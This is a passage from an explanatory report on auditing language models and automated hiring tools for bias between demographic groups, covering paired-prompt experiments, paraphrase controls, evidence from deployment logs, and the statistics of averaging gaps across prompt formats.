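The order of the candidates also affected their rankings. In the disguised rankings, the first-listed applicant gained 0.11 positions, or about one place in every nine rankings. This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest racial or gender gap, but the data are too imprecise to establish that the order effect is larger.

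The effect of order was stronger when models had to choose one of two people. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, tested 20 models on decisions such as promotions, mortgages and asylum. In about 24,000 choices, the models picked the first-listed person 57.2% of the time. A group whose members always came second would have a selection rate of 42.8% and an impact ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. Order favours no group by itself, but it would if an employer listed applicants by something that differs between groups, such as application date. Shuffling the list or running each comparison in both orders prevents this.

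Rozado also found that the models chose women over men 56.4% of the time, which gives men an impact ratio of 0.77. When the prompts kept gendered names but dropped the explicit gender label, the share of women fell to 54.1% and the ratio rose to 0.85. When the chosen person would lose a job or a home, the choices were nearly even. Ethnic differences were tiny throughout. Vohra and Ravikiran found no gender gap that remained significant after correction. Their prompts had no gender label, and their disguised rankings compared applications of different quality, so a name may have had less influence than it would in a forced choice between two people.

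### A paraphrase as the control

Changing "he" to "she" in a prompt also changes its wording, and models can respond to almost any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compared to What?* using 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. When they swapped all the gendered words, a model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%, and the difference was not significant. A model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but significant difference.

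The harmless rewording is a paraphrase control. It shows how much a model's output changes after any edit, so that an auditor can test whether a change of gender has an effect beyond that. The test has six steps:

1. Swap the gendered words in a prompt and count what share of the text changed.
2. Paraphrase the original so that about the same share changes. For one short case, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" was enough.
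3. Record the probability that the model gives to each answer for the original, the swapped version and the paraphrase.
4. Calculate how far each edit moved the probabilities. Yang and colleagues mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities that do not overlap.
5. For each prompt, subtract the paraphrase's divergence from the swap's.
6. Test whether the average of these differences is above zero, and correct for the number of tests.

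The test statistic for the last step is:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of prompts)

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 80% for the original, 70% after the swap and 75% after the paraphrase. The divergence from the original is 0.0097 for the swap and 0.0026 for the paraphrase, so this prompt contributes a difference of 0.0071. The answer is "yes" all three times, so a count of changed answers would miss these shifts in probability. Subtracting within each prompt also keeps differences between easy and hard cases from obscuring the result.

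The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit that changes the person, because larger edits change more answers. On one question about treatment, paraphrases that altered 5% of the text changed 6% of a model's answers, while those that altered 60% changed 14%.

Using a paraphrased prompt as the control, Yang and colleagues re-examined an earlier study in which models had seemed sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing. They ran 120 tests on two models, and only five remained significant. All five involved the smaller model and colourful language, such as exclamations, and none involved gender. Re-running the unchanged prompt would not have been a sufficient control. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than re-running the prompt did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not clearly change them more than the paraphrase did.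 With only 100 cases, the tests could have missed small effects.

They also gave two Llama models the scenarios Tamkin and colleagues used in 2023. Some raw gaps were large. For example, being Black more than doubled the odds of a favourable decision from the larger model. Yet none of the 14 comparisons by race, gender or age significantly exceeded the paraphrase control. This does not refute the 2023 result, because the models were different.

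### Change without direction

An edit can introduce a bias even if it changes only about as many answers as a paraphrase does. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 applications through a hiring model. A paraphrase changes 141 decisions, turning 71 rejections into acceptances and 70 acceptances into rejections. Changing the applicants from men to women changes 149 decisions, turning 29 rejections into acceptances and 120 acceptances into rejections. The flip rates are similar, at 14.1% and 14.9%, but the paraphrase adds only one acceptance overall, while women end up with 91 fewer acceptances than men.

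The Jensen–Shannon divergence also doesn't show the direction of a change, so a rise from 80% to 88% counts almost as much as a fall from 80% to 70%. An auditor who suspects a bias against women should therefore average the signed changes.

Yang and colleagues had a model, Qwen3-32B, decide whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse, before and after swapping the person's gender. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.49 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. If there were no real bias, the chance of such a consistent shift would be far below one in a billion. However, swapping the gender changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing the biography did, because the model was very sure about most of the biographies, so a small shift rarely changed its decision.

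The bias is statistically significant but small. The log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.49 is about 0.03 standard deviations. The rating advantage for Black job applicants, which was not significant after correction, was 0.04. "Clear bias" and "no significant difference" can therefore describe effects of about the same size, partly because one study had thousands of different texts and the other had twelve per domain. A shift this small matters only for applicants close to the cut-off.

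### Human rights for different peoples

Paired prompts can also change the group a question is about, which suits questions about values. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (Javed, Yanni and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models whether people of 205 national and ethnic identities should have particular rights, such as the right to a fair hearing. All 23 questions came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which grants these rights to everyone, so "yes" is the correct answer for every group and the standard for judging the models. The study counted hedging, where an answer presented an opposing view, and non-affirmation, where an answer did not amount to a yes.

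No model hedged about slavery or torture. The models hedged most on the right to take part in elections, and they most often failed to clearly affirm the right to return to one's country. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the identities, the highest share. Hedging depended significantly on the identity in four of the seven models, and failure to clearly affirm a right did so in a different set of four.

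The evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro is strong, but some of the other results are fragile. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, hedged for only 3.9% of the identities. Its published figures are consistent with nine hedged answers out of about 4,700, two of them about the same identity. The standard test gives this a p-value of 0.036 but is unreliable for such rare events. If nine hedges were spread across the identities at random, at least two would be about the same identity about one time in six. Each model also answered each question only once, so nobody knows whether it would hedge about the same identity again.

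Javed and colleagues conclude that identity matters more than conflict, statelessness or wealth, but their comparison does not establish this for conflict or statelessness. For those two factors, they compare values of Cramér's V, a measure of association that tends to be higher when there are more categories. With 205 identities and this many answers, chance alone produces a value of about 0.21, close to what several of the models scored. When the groups are divided only into stateless and other, chance produces less than 0.02.

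The wording of the question also changed the results. When the researchers added "Given their history" to the questions, hedging depended significantly on identity in all seven models. When they asked whether people should be denied a right, significant dependence became less common. The models hedged more with the first wording, and more hedging makes any pattern easier to detect, so the gaps between identities may have changed less than these counts suggest. Still, an auditor's verdict could have depended on which wording they used.

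### Details in the system prompt

A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions that users do not see. The prompt may also contain facts about the user, including some saved from earlier conversations. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether it matters where such facts appear. They told six commercial models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message.

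In five of the six models, descriptions of other groups varied more with the user's identity when that identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists serve to maintain an unjust status quo when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but its description was neutral when the user's message contained the same fact. Placement also affected decisions. In a scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped its second and third choices depending on where the information that the user was Black appeared, even though the user was not one of the patients.

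Placement alone may not explain these differences, because the system prompt also instructed the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. That instruction could explain much of the slant in the descriptions. Either way, an auditor who tests a model without the client's real system prompt, including any stored facts about users, is not testing the product the client uses.

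### What a name cannot show

A model may not associate a name with the group it is meant to signal. Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess a user's race from the prompt. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 guessed correctly 99% of the time. When the prompt instead used a name typical of Black Americans, it guessed that the user was Black only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. Llama 3.1 did so 5% to 11% of the time. If changing the name has no effect, the model may be treating the groups equally, or it may not have connected the name with a group.

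Yet a model can treat groups differently without identifying them. A third model, OLMo 2, never identified the writers of African American English as Black, but it showed the largest difference of any model between its answers to them and its answers to standard English. Across all the combinations of model and task, a single type of signal pointed in the opposite direction from most signals in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Names seldom did so. The exceptions were mostly dialect and earlier conversations, which are closer to how people reveal their background in practice.

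A single name may also have an effect of its own. Young and Matthews used two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. One model, Gemma 3, rated the pain of the other seven groups an average of 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An auditor who had used only Greg Baker might have reported a bias against White men that was mostly a reaction to one name.

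Names also suggest social class and whether a person is foreign, but they reveal nothing about most disabilities and little about religion. To test for religious bias, the auditor of the cover-letter tool would need another signal, such as volunteer work for a church. The model might respond to the volunteer work itself, so the comparison letter should mention similar work for a secular charity.

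Paired prompts have a larger limitation, even when they signal a person's group perfectly. Because they hold everything else constant, they can detect a model that reacts to the group, but not disparate impact from criteria that ignore it, such as a preference for cover letters in an individualist tone. The models in the charity study applied another such criterion when they gave less to people who mentioned a drinking problem, whatever their names. This would disadvantage any group whose members mention such problems more often. To find these effects, an auditor has to compare the applications that members of each group actually write.

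## Evidence from systems in use

Records of a system in use contain the letters applicants wrote, the prompts the employer ran and the outcome of each application, which an experimenter would have to invent. If recruiters used three prompts all year, one of them for 80% of applications, the auditor can see from the log which formats to test and how much weight to give each. But the auditor has less control than in an experiment, because real applicants from different groups differ in many ways at once. Their group membership is also often unrecorded.

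### A hiring tool that passed overall and failed by job

The company pymetrics screens job applicants by having them play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role. The model scores applicants from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. An auditor would compute selection rates for a language model in the same way, but the study provides no evidence about prompt effects because the pymetrics models are not language models and take no prompts.

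Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by researchers at pymetrics also pooled all positions and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. A position failed if a group's impact ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 136 failed. Some failures would occur by chance, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. That left 82 positions, or 10.6%, but these received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions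 failed, and those positions received 15% of applications. If everyone who applied to the failing positions had been recommended at the most favoured group's rate, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have gone forward.

The correction mattered most for Hispanic applicants, for whom it cut the share of positions that failed the test from 6.1% to 0.8%. The remaining counts may still be slightly high because each test compares a group with whichever group had the highest rate at that position, and the highest of several rates is partly due to chance.

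In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, illustrated the effect of pooling with a model that selects too many members of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. The pymetrics result is probably due less to this kind of cancellation than to dilution, in which averaging in positions with no gap makes a gap elsewhere look smaller. Suppose four positions each receive equal numbers of Black and White applicants and recommend 60% of the White applicants. Three recommend 60% of the Black applicants, but the fourth recommends only 40%. The fourth position has an impact ratio of 0.67, while the pooled ratio is 55/60, or 0.92. If large gaps in opposite directions had cancelled out, many positions should have failed for White applicants, but only 0.5% did.

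The problem also varied by occupation. The table gives results for Black applicants in the five largest occupational groups, though more than half of the 772 positions had no occupation code.

| Occupation | Positions tested | Positions that failed after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 16.7% |
| Management | 34 | 14.7% |
| Business and finance | 115 | 13.9% |
| Office and administrative support | 41 | 7.3% |
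| Sales | 64 | 3.1% |

All of these groups had an overall ratio above 0.80, so pooling by occupation hid the failures too. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend auditing each position, and they note that the official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to merge data from different employers.

Race was self-reported, and 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups. The researchers did not guess the missing answers, so they had to leave out those applicants, as well as positions with fewer than 30 reports. They expect to have undercounted the harm as a result. That is plausible for the totals, but the measured gaps between groups could be too large or too small if people who report their race differ from those who don't. The researchers also had no data on final hires or job performance, so their evidence bears on the first step of a disparate impact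 case but not on the employer's justification.

Because the records track people across employers, they also show repeated rejection. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from any of them. If rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 41.8% per position, the figure would have been about 3%. In an earlier field experiment with about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, rejections by different companies were close to independent. Employers who share a language model might also reject the same people repeatedly, but the pymetrics data cannot show whether they do.

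### Real requests under different names

ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested whether the name affects the response. The researchers took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and had models answer them again under a different user name. The names signalled two genders and four racial groups, so the researchers did not need to know who had written the messages. The study is therefore a paired-prompt experiment on real requests, not an observation of what different groups received.

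A language model then compared the answers and looked for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Chance can produce such a pair or its reverse, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes. For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% of pairs across random English requests. It was above 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, but below 1% for every other model on every task. The accuracy and clarity of the answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. The judging model's assessments matched those of human raters well for gender but less well for race, so the racial results are less certain.

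Changing a single word in a prompt can affect whether a model responds differently to different names. In one example, a user asked ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT chose each meaning depended on the user's name, but this difference disappeared when the researchers replaced "5" with "some".

OpenAI now uses a fixed test based on this study. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes it as more than 600 prompts that produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini, comparing only male and female names. OpenAI chose prompts about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the bias in typical use. Dividing by ten is reasonable only if the tenfold difference also holds for newer models, whose biases may appear on other requests. OpenAI could check this using prompts that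 resemble real, de-identified traffic, which it already uses to test for prohibited content, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card*.

### What users had talked about before

PRISM is a collection of 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and people from 75 countries, who reported their own gender, age, ethnicity, religion and other characteristics. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed each conversation before questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking, such as whether a symptom requires a doctor. In some subject areas, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 answered more than half of the questions significantly differently for Black and White users, or for women and men.

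Most of the differences Kearney and colleagues found were small, although they call the models "extremely sensitive" to identity. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. For medicine and law, they selected the questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence has the most effect on the answer. They also measured the probability of "yes", which can shift without changing the answer.

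Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, repeated the test with three other models, added a second collection of 26,521 conversations, and recorded the actual answers. Where salary gaps were significant, the most distant groups differed by $342 on average and $883 at most. On the yes-or-no questions, such groups received different answers to at most two questions out of 50. The recommended salary varied much more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000.

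The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. Models recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about job searches or tight budgets. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma 3 recommended to two users.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
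| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Topics can still produce a group effect, because groups talk about different things. Younger users discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why the salaries recommended to them were slightly lower. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that 11% of the tested links between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. But when Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical models, the influence of the demographic characteristics fell by only about 15%. Topic therefore seems to explain a modest part of the gaps, which were already small.

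An auditor who compares only a few conversations from each group could easily mistake a difference in topic for a difference in treatment. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), for example, used five PRISM conversations for each characteristic and did not control for their content.

These conversations are also less natural than those in a company's own logs. The participants were paid, and in 61% of the PRISM conversations they were instructed to discuss their values or something controversial. The researchers then added the question about salary or symptoms themselves.

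*Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic's study of Claude, analyzed unaltered real conversations. Users expressed values in 64.3% of them. Claude strongly supported those values in 28.2% of its responses, mildly supported them in 14.5% and reframed them in 6.6%. It mostly gave strong support to users who expressed values such as community building, and it tended to respond with similar values. A questionnaire given to the model with no user involved could miss this mirroring. The study sorts conversations by task and expressed values, not by users' demographic group, so it cannot measure differences between groups. If one group more often expressed values that Claude reframes, its members would get less support, but an auditor would need to know who belonged to the group to detect this.

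### Guessing who the users are

When a log contains no demographic data, an auditor could use a language model to guess it. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried this on the PRISM conversations with Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. The model did better than always naming the most common category on only two of seven characteristics, gender and English proficiency. For ethnicity it scored 68.4 out of 100, while always naming the largest group would have scored 73.2.

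Wrong labels usually make a real gap look smaller. With two groups and errors unrelated to the outcome, the relation is:

measured gap = (a − b) × true gap

Suppose a tool recommends 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. If 40% of the applicants labelled Black are White, and 10% of those labelled White are Black, the measured rates are 58.5% for applicants labelled White and 51% for those labelled Black. The measured gap is half the true one, and the ratio rises to 0.87, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum ratio of 0.8, appears to pass.

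Errors in guessed group labels may also be related to the outcome. If the model that guesses users' ages labels them as young because they discuss job searches, and the audited model recommends lower salaries after such discussions, the auditor will find an age gap even if there is none. Self-reports avoid this problem, but users must agree to give them, and the auditor must then protect a file that links their conversations to their race or religion.

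### Live news and crowds

Fixed tests become less useful as models change and developers tune them to familiar prompts. GPF-LiveNews, which Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026) present in *GPF-LIVENEWS*, uses fresh BBC and Reuters stories instead. Each story goes into seven kinds of question under 42 stated identities, such as "Muslim" or "Rural American", which makes 294 prompts per model. The pilot covered 23 models and four batches of news. The score measures how much the answers differ between identities:

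framing score = difference between identities − difference between repeated answers for the same identity

If answers for different identities differ by 0.30 on average and repeated answers differ by 0.22, the score is 0.08. The protocol sets negative scores to zero, so chance would leave the average slightly above zero even if identity had no effect. Repeating a prompt is also a weaker control than paraphrasing it.

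A high score is hard to interpret. The questions ask how the news affects the user or the user's community, and the system prompt tells the model to describe the effect on the group, so answers for different groups should differ. The pilot also compared the answers' wording rather than their meaning, so two otherwise identical answers count as different if one mentions Catholics and the other Hindus. Haque and colleagues accept that a score describes only the period observed, and they require people to review high-scoring cases before anyone calls them harmful. An auditor would also need to repeat some old stories in every round to tell a change in the model from a change in the news.

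Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, tested whether ordinary people could help decide which biases to investigate. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write everyday dilemmas based on an American time-use survey, then make choices in the role of invented people of different races, genders and political views. In 506 dilemmas, the groups chose significantly differently. This number does not show how common such differences are, because the researchers retried unsuccessful dilemmas up to three times and did not correct for the extra tests. Two other models reproduced the order of the groups in more than 90% of the dilemmas they were given, but they played the same invented people, whose descriptions may already have contained the stereotypes.

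In August and October 2026, 500 American adults compared pairs of cases and chose which one deserved review first. Individuals made the same choice in 52.9% of repeated comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Their combined choices still ranked 70 of 306 cases clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 when the data were randomly shuffled. Participants gave priority to cases with high stakes and to groups whose members all chose alike. The size of the gap mattered only for political views.

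Some participants also dismissed biases that matched their own stereotypes. When female characters were more likely to set off an outdoor siren because of a stranger at the door, one participant objected to the portrayal of women as fearful, and another wrote that it "definitely fits". A crowd can therefore suggest cases an auditor would have overlooked, but its lack of concern is poor evidence that a case is harmless. These participants were also judging simulated choices rather than reporting how a chatbot had treated them.

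### Where observation and experiments differ

Evidence from real use and from paired-prompt studies mostly agrees on the effect of names. The low rate of stereotypes in ChatGPT's responses to real requests is consistent with the paired-prompt studies that found no significant gaps. Tonneau and colleagues likewise found little or no average difference between Black and White users when race was signaled by a name or a real earlier conversation. Dialect and stated race produced differences more often.

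The direction of the gaps is less consistent. Kearney and colleagues found lower salary recommendations for non-White users, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran found hiring ratings that slightly favoured Black applicants. The two studies used different models, tasks and signals of race, so neither result refutes the other.

The pymetrics tool disadvantaged Black applicants at dozens of positions without seeing a name. A paired-prompt test changes only the signal of a person's group, such as a name, so it could not have found that disparity. The result therefore conflicts less sharply with paired-prompt findings than it appears to. Observing a system in use can reveal such a gap, but without matched applicants it cannot show whether the gap comes from a reaction to the person's group or from other differences between the applicants.

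An auditor with access to real cover letters can compare the model's selection rates across groups and also test the effect of swapping the names. If the rates for two groups differ by eight percentage points on the original letters, and swapping the names changes the gap by one point, most of the gap comes from something other than the names. The auditor can then examine tone, education and experience, and ask the employer to justify whatever raises an applicant's chance of selection.

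Access to data usually depends on the company. Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research, but the access ended in December 2025. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access. Outsiders cannot reproduce OpenAI's name study because the conversations are private, but they can apply its method to public conversations. The employer with the cover-letter tool can collect the data itself. It can save each letter with the prompt, model version, score and decision, and invite applicants to state their religion on a separate form that the model never receives.

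## Estimating a gap between groups across many prompt formats

An auditor who has the employer's log of letters, prompts and scores will probably find a different gap between groups for each prompt. Before averaging these gaps, the auditor has to state which population of prompt formats the average describes and how much weight each format gets. The weights come from the log, which records how often recruiters used each prompt. A new system has no log, so the auditor has to propose a population, such as every reasonable way to ask the model for a score from 1 to 10, and justify that choice.

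Published fairness results often omit how evaluators sampled and weighted their prompts. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, propose a standard "Fairness Card" on which evaluators would report this. In their experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, wrote about Christian and Muslim men and women. They measured the share of outputs that contained stereotyped words and flagged any group above 5%. When the model continued a story, all four groups exceeded 5%, and the highest rate was 23%. When it wrote a personnel memo, the highest rate was 4%.

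Vladimirova and colleagues conclude that the evaluator's choice of prompt determines the verdict. But their rule tests each group's rate separately, and the story prompts pushed all four groups past the threshold together. That may be a serious problem, but it is a different one from unequal treatment. Averaged over all the prompts, the groups differed by at most six percentage points on any measure. An audit for unequal effects should compare groups within the same format, because this removes any effect the format has on all groups alike.

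### More formats or more applications

Suppose an application's score is the sum of an overall average, a part that depends on the applicant's group, a part that depends on the format, a part that depends on the combination of the two, and noise. Subtracting group B's average score from group A's in the same format removes the overall average and the format's own part. What remains is the gap in format f:

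D_f = δ + ι_f + e_f

Here δ is the average gap over the population of formats, which the auditor wants to estimate. The format-by-group interaction, ι_f, is how much format f widens or narrows that gap. The sampling error, e_f, comes from the particular applications in the test and the model's random draws. A format that adds a point to every score leaves D_f unchanged, so once the auditor has tested enough applications to make e_f small, only the interaction can move D_f far from δ.

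If the auditor samples F formats, weights them equally and tests n different applications per group in each, the variance of the average gap is:

variance = σ_ι²/F + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/(F × n)

σ_ι is the standard deviation of the interaction across formats, and σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of individual outcomes within each group. For a yes-or-no decision with selection rate p, the outcome variance is p(1 − p). Adding formats shrinks both terms, but testing more applications per format shrinks only the second and leaves σ_ι²/F unchanged.

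The formula holds only if each format uses different application letters. If the auditor runs the same fifty letters through every format, their quirks affect every result, and the formula needs a third term that shrinks only as the number of letters grows. The founder names in Facchini's re-audit caused the same problem. Paired prompts avoid most of it because both groups get the same letters.

The cancellation also depends on what the auditor measures. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve, and group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation below group A's. With the cut-off at group A's average, 50% of group A and 40% of group B pass. If another format raises every score by one standard deviation, 84% and 77% pass. The gap in scores is unchanged, but the gap in selection rates falls from about ten points to seven. With a fixed cut-off, an employer's decisions can therefore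 show an interaction between group and format even when the scores show none.

Ratios are even more sensitive to prompt format than gaps are. Selection rates of 60% and 50% give an impact ratio of 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. If a stricter format lowers both rates by 30 points, to 30% and 20%, the gap is still ten points but the ratio falls to 0.67, which fails. The lower ratio is reasonable, since a ten-point gap matters more when few people are selected. But averaging ratios from strict and lenient formats mixes the model's treatment of groups with its general strictness. It is better to estimate the gap first and then convert it to a ratio at the employer's actual selection rate.

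### An example with five formats

An auditor tests five equally weighted formats, each on 1,600 applications from group A and 1,600 from group B, with new applications every time.

| Format | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 54% | 6 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 5 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | 4 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 55% | 42% | 13 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 45% | 33% | 12 | 0.73 |
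| All five | 50% | 42% | 8 | 0.84 |

The pooled ratio passes the four-fifths rule, although two formats fail it. If the auditor ignores the formats and treats the data as 8,000 applications per group, the standard error of the gap is just under 0.8 points and the 95% interval runs from 6.5 to 9.5 points. With group A's rate held at its average of 50%, that interval corresponds to ratios from about 0.81 to 0.87, all above the threshold.

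If the five formats are a sample from a larger population, the auditor has only five observations of the gap: 6, 5, 4, 13 and 12 points. Their standard deviation is 4.18, so the standard error of their average is 4.18/√5, or 1.87. With so few observations, a 95% interval has to extend 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96. It runs from 2.8 to 13.2 points, or from about 0.74 to 0.94 as a ratio. Using the fixed 50% to get the ratio is a simplification, but it makes little difference here, since averaging the logarithms of the five ratios doesn't require it and gives 0.74 to 0.95.

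The auditor can also estimate how much of the spread comes from the formats. The variance of the five gaps is 17.5. With 1,600 applications per group, sampling error accounts for about 3.0 of that. The remaining 14.5 comes from the interaction, so σ_ι is about 3.8 points. The auditor can then put these figures into the variance formula to estimate how precise other designs would be.

| Formats | Applications per group in each | Total per group | Margin on each side of the average gap |
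|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,600 | 8,000 | 5.2 points |
| 5 | 16,000 | 80,000 | 4.8 points |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 2.4 points |
| 40 | 200 | 8,000 | 2.0 points |

Ten times as many applications would narrow the interval by less than a tenth, while spreading the original 8,000 over twenty formats would more than halve it without adding queries. These projections are rough because five formats are too few to estimate the spread well. If the gaps follow a bell curve, their standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 12 points.

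The weights given to formats can matter as much as the number of formats. If format 1 handled 80% of applications and the other four handled 5% each, the ratio would be 0.89. If format 4 handled the 80% instead, it would be 0.78. The measurements are the same in both cases, so the auditor needs the log to determine which ratio describes the employer's system.

### Generalizability theory and mixed-effects models

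Psychologists developed this kind of arithmetic for exams, where a score can depend on the grader, the question and the day. Classical test theory combines these sources of variation into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits the error into separate components, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. Researchers estimate the components in a first study and use the results to plan a second. If scores vary more between graders than between questions, the exam board should add a grader before it adds a question. The table of designs above applies the same reasoning to prompt formats.

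In this theory, the analyst must name the object of measurement, the thing whose differences the test should detect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studies benchmarks scored by a language model and takes the AI system as the object. It calls the usual remedy of running more questions "futile" against one component of the error, which does not shrink as questions are added. In an audit of group effects, the object is the difference between groups, and adding more applications cannot remove the error from the format-by-group interaction. The paper also runs every combination three times, because a single run cannot separate the model's random variation from real interactions.

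A mixed-effects model estimates all the components together from the individual outcomes. It distinguishes fixed effects, for conditions the analyst chose deliberately, from random effects, for conditions that stand for a larger population. A suitable model for the employer's audit would be:

score = group (fixed) + format (random) + format × group (random) + application (random) + noise

If the auditor leaves out the third term, the interval for the gap comes out almost as narrow as if they had ignored the formats. The software still reports how much the formats vary, but that variation cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. The mistake is easy to make because the analysis still looks as if it allows for prompt effects.

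In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argued for using mixed models in AI evaluation. Its *New Report* distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Intervals for population accuracy are wider, and two AI models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not in the population. On data from 22 leading AI models, mixed models gave narrower intervals for population accuracy than simple averages did, but they rely on more assumptions. The same distinction applies to prompt formats. In the five-format example, 6.5 to 9.5 points is a sound interval for the average gap over those five formats, and 2.8 to 13.2 points is the interval for the population of formats they came from.

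*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that an interval based on one set-up can be too narrow for estimating an average across many. Messing had three language models judge 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers under five prompts each. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In simulations, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one prompt worked reasonably well with 100 pairs. With 2,000 pairs, it contained the right value only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the average for that one set-up. Intervals that allowed for variation between judges and prompts contained the right value at least 95% of the time. They were somewhat too wide for this test, which defined the right value as the average over those same judges and prompts.

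### How large the interaction is in practice

Most published figures on prompt variance measure the effect a format has on all groups equally, which cancels in a comparison between groups, so an auditor can't use them for σ_ι. The figures also vary widely. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas to the prompt, but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%, while the choice of judging model contributed 44%.

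The nearest well-measured equivalent comes from comparing models. Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranks models on command-line tasks, and each model works through a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools. A harness that helps all models equally doesn't affect the ranking, just as a format that raises every group's scores equally doesn't affect the gap between groups. The ranking can still be affected by the interaction between model and harness, because a harness may help some models more than others. Messing used results for 17 models under six harnesses to estimate this interaction, and found a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals, which reflect only variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, did not overlap for four of the sixteen pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing also accounted for variation between tasks and the interaction,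 the intervals overlapped for all sixteen pairs.

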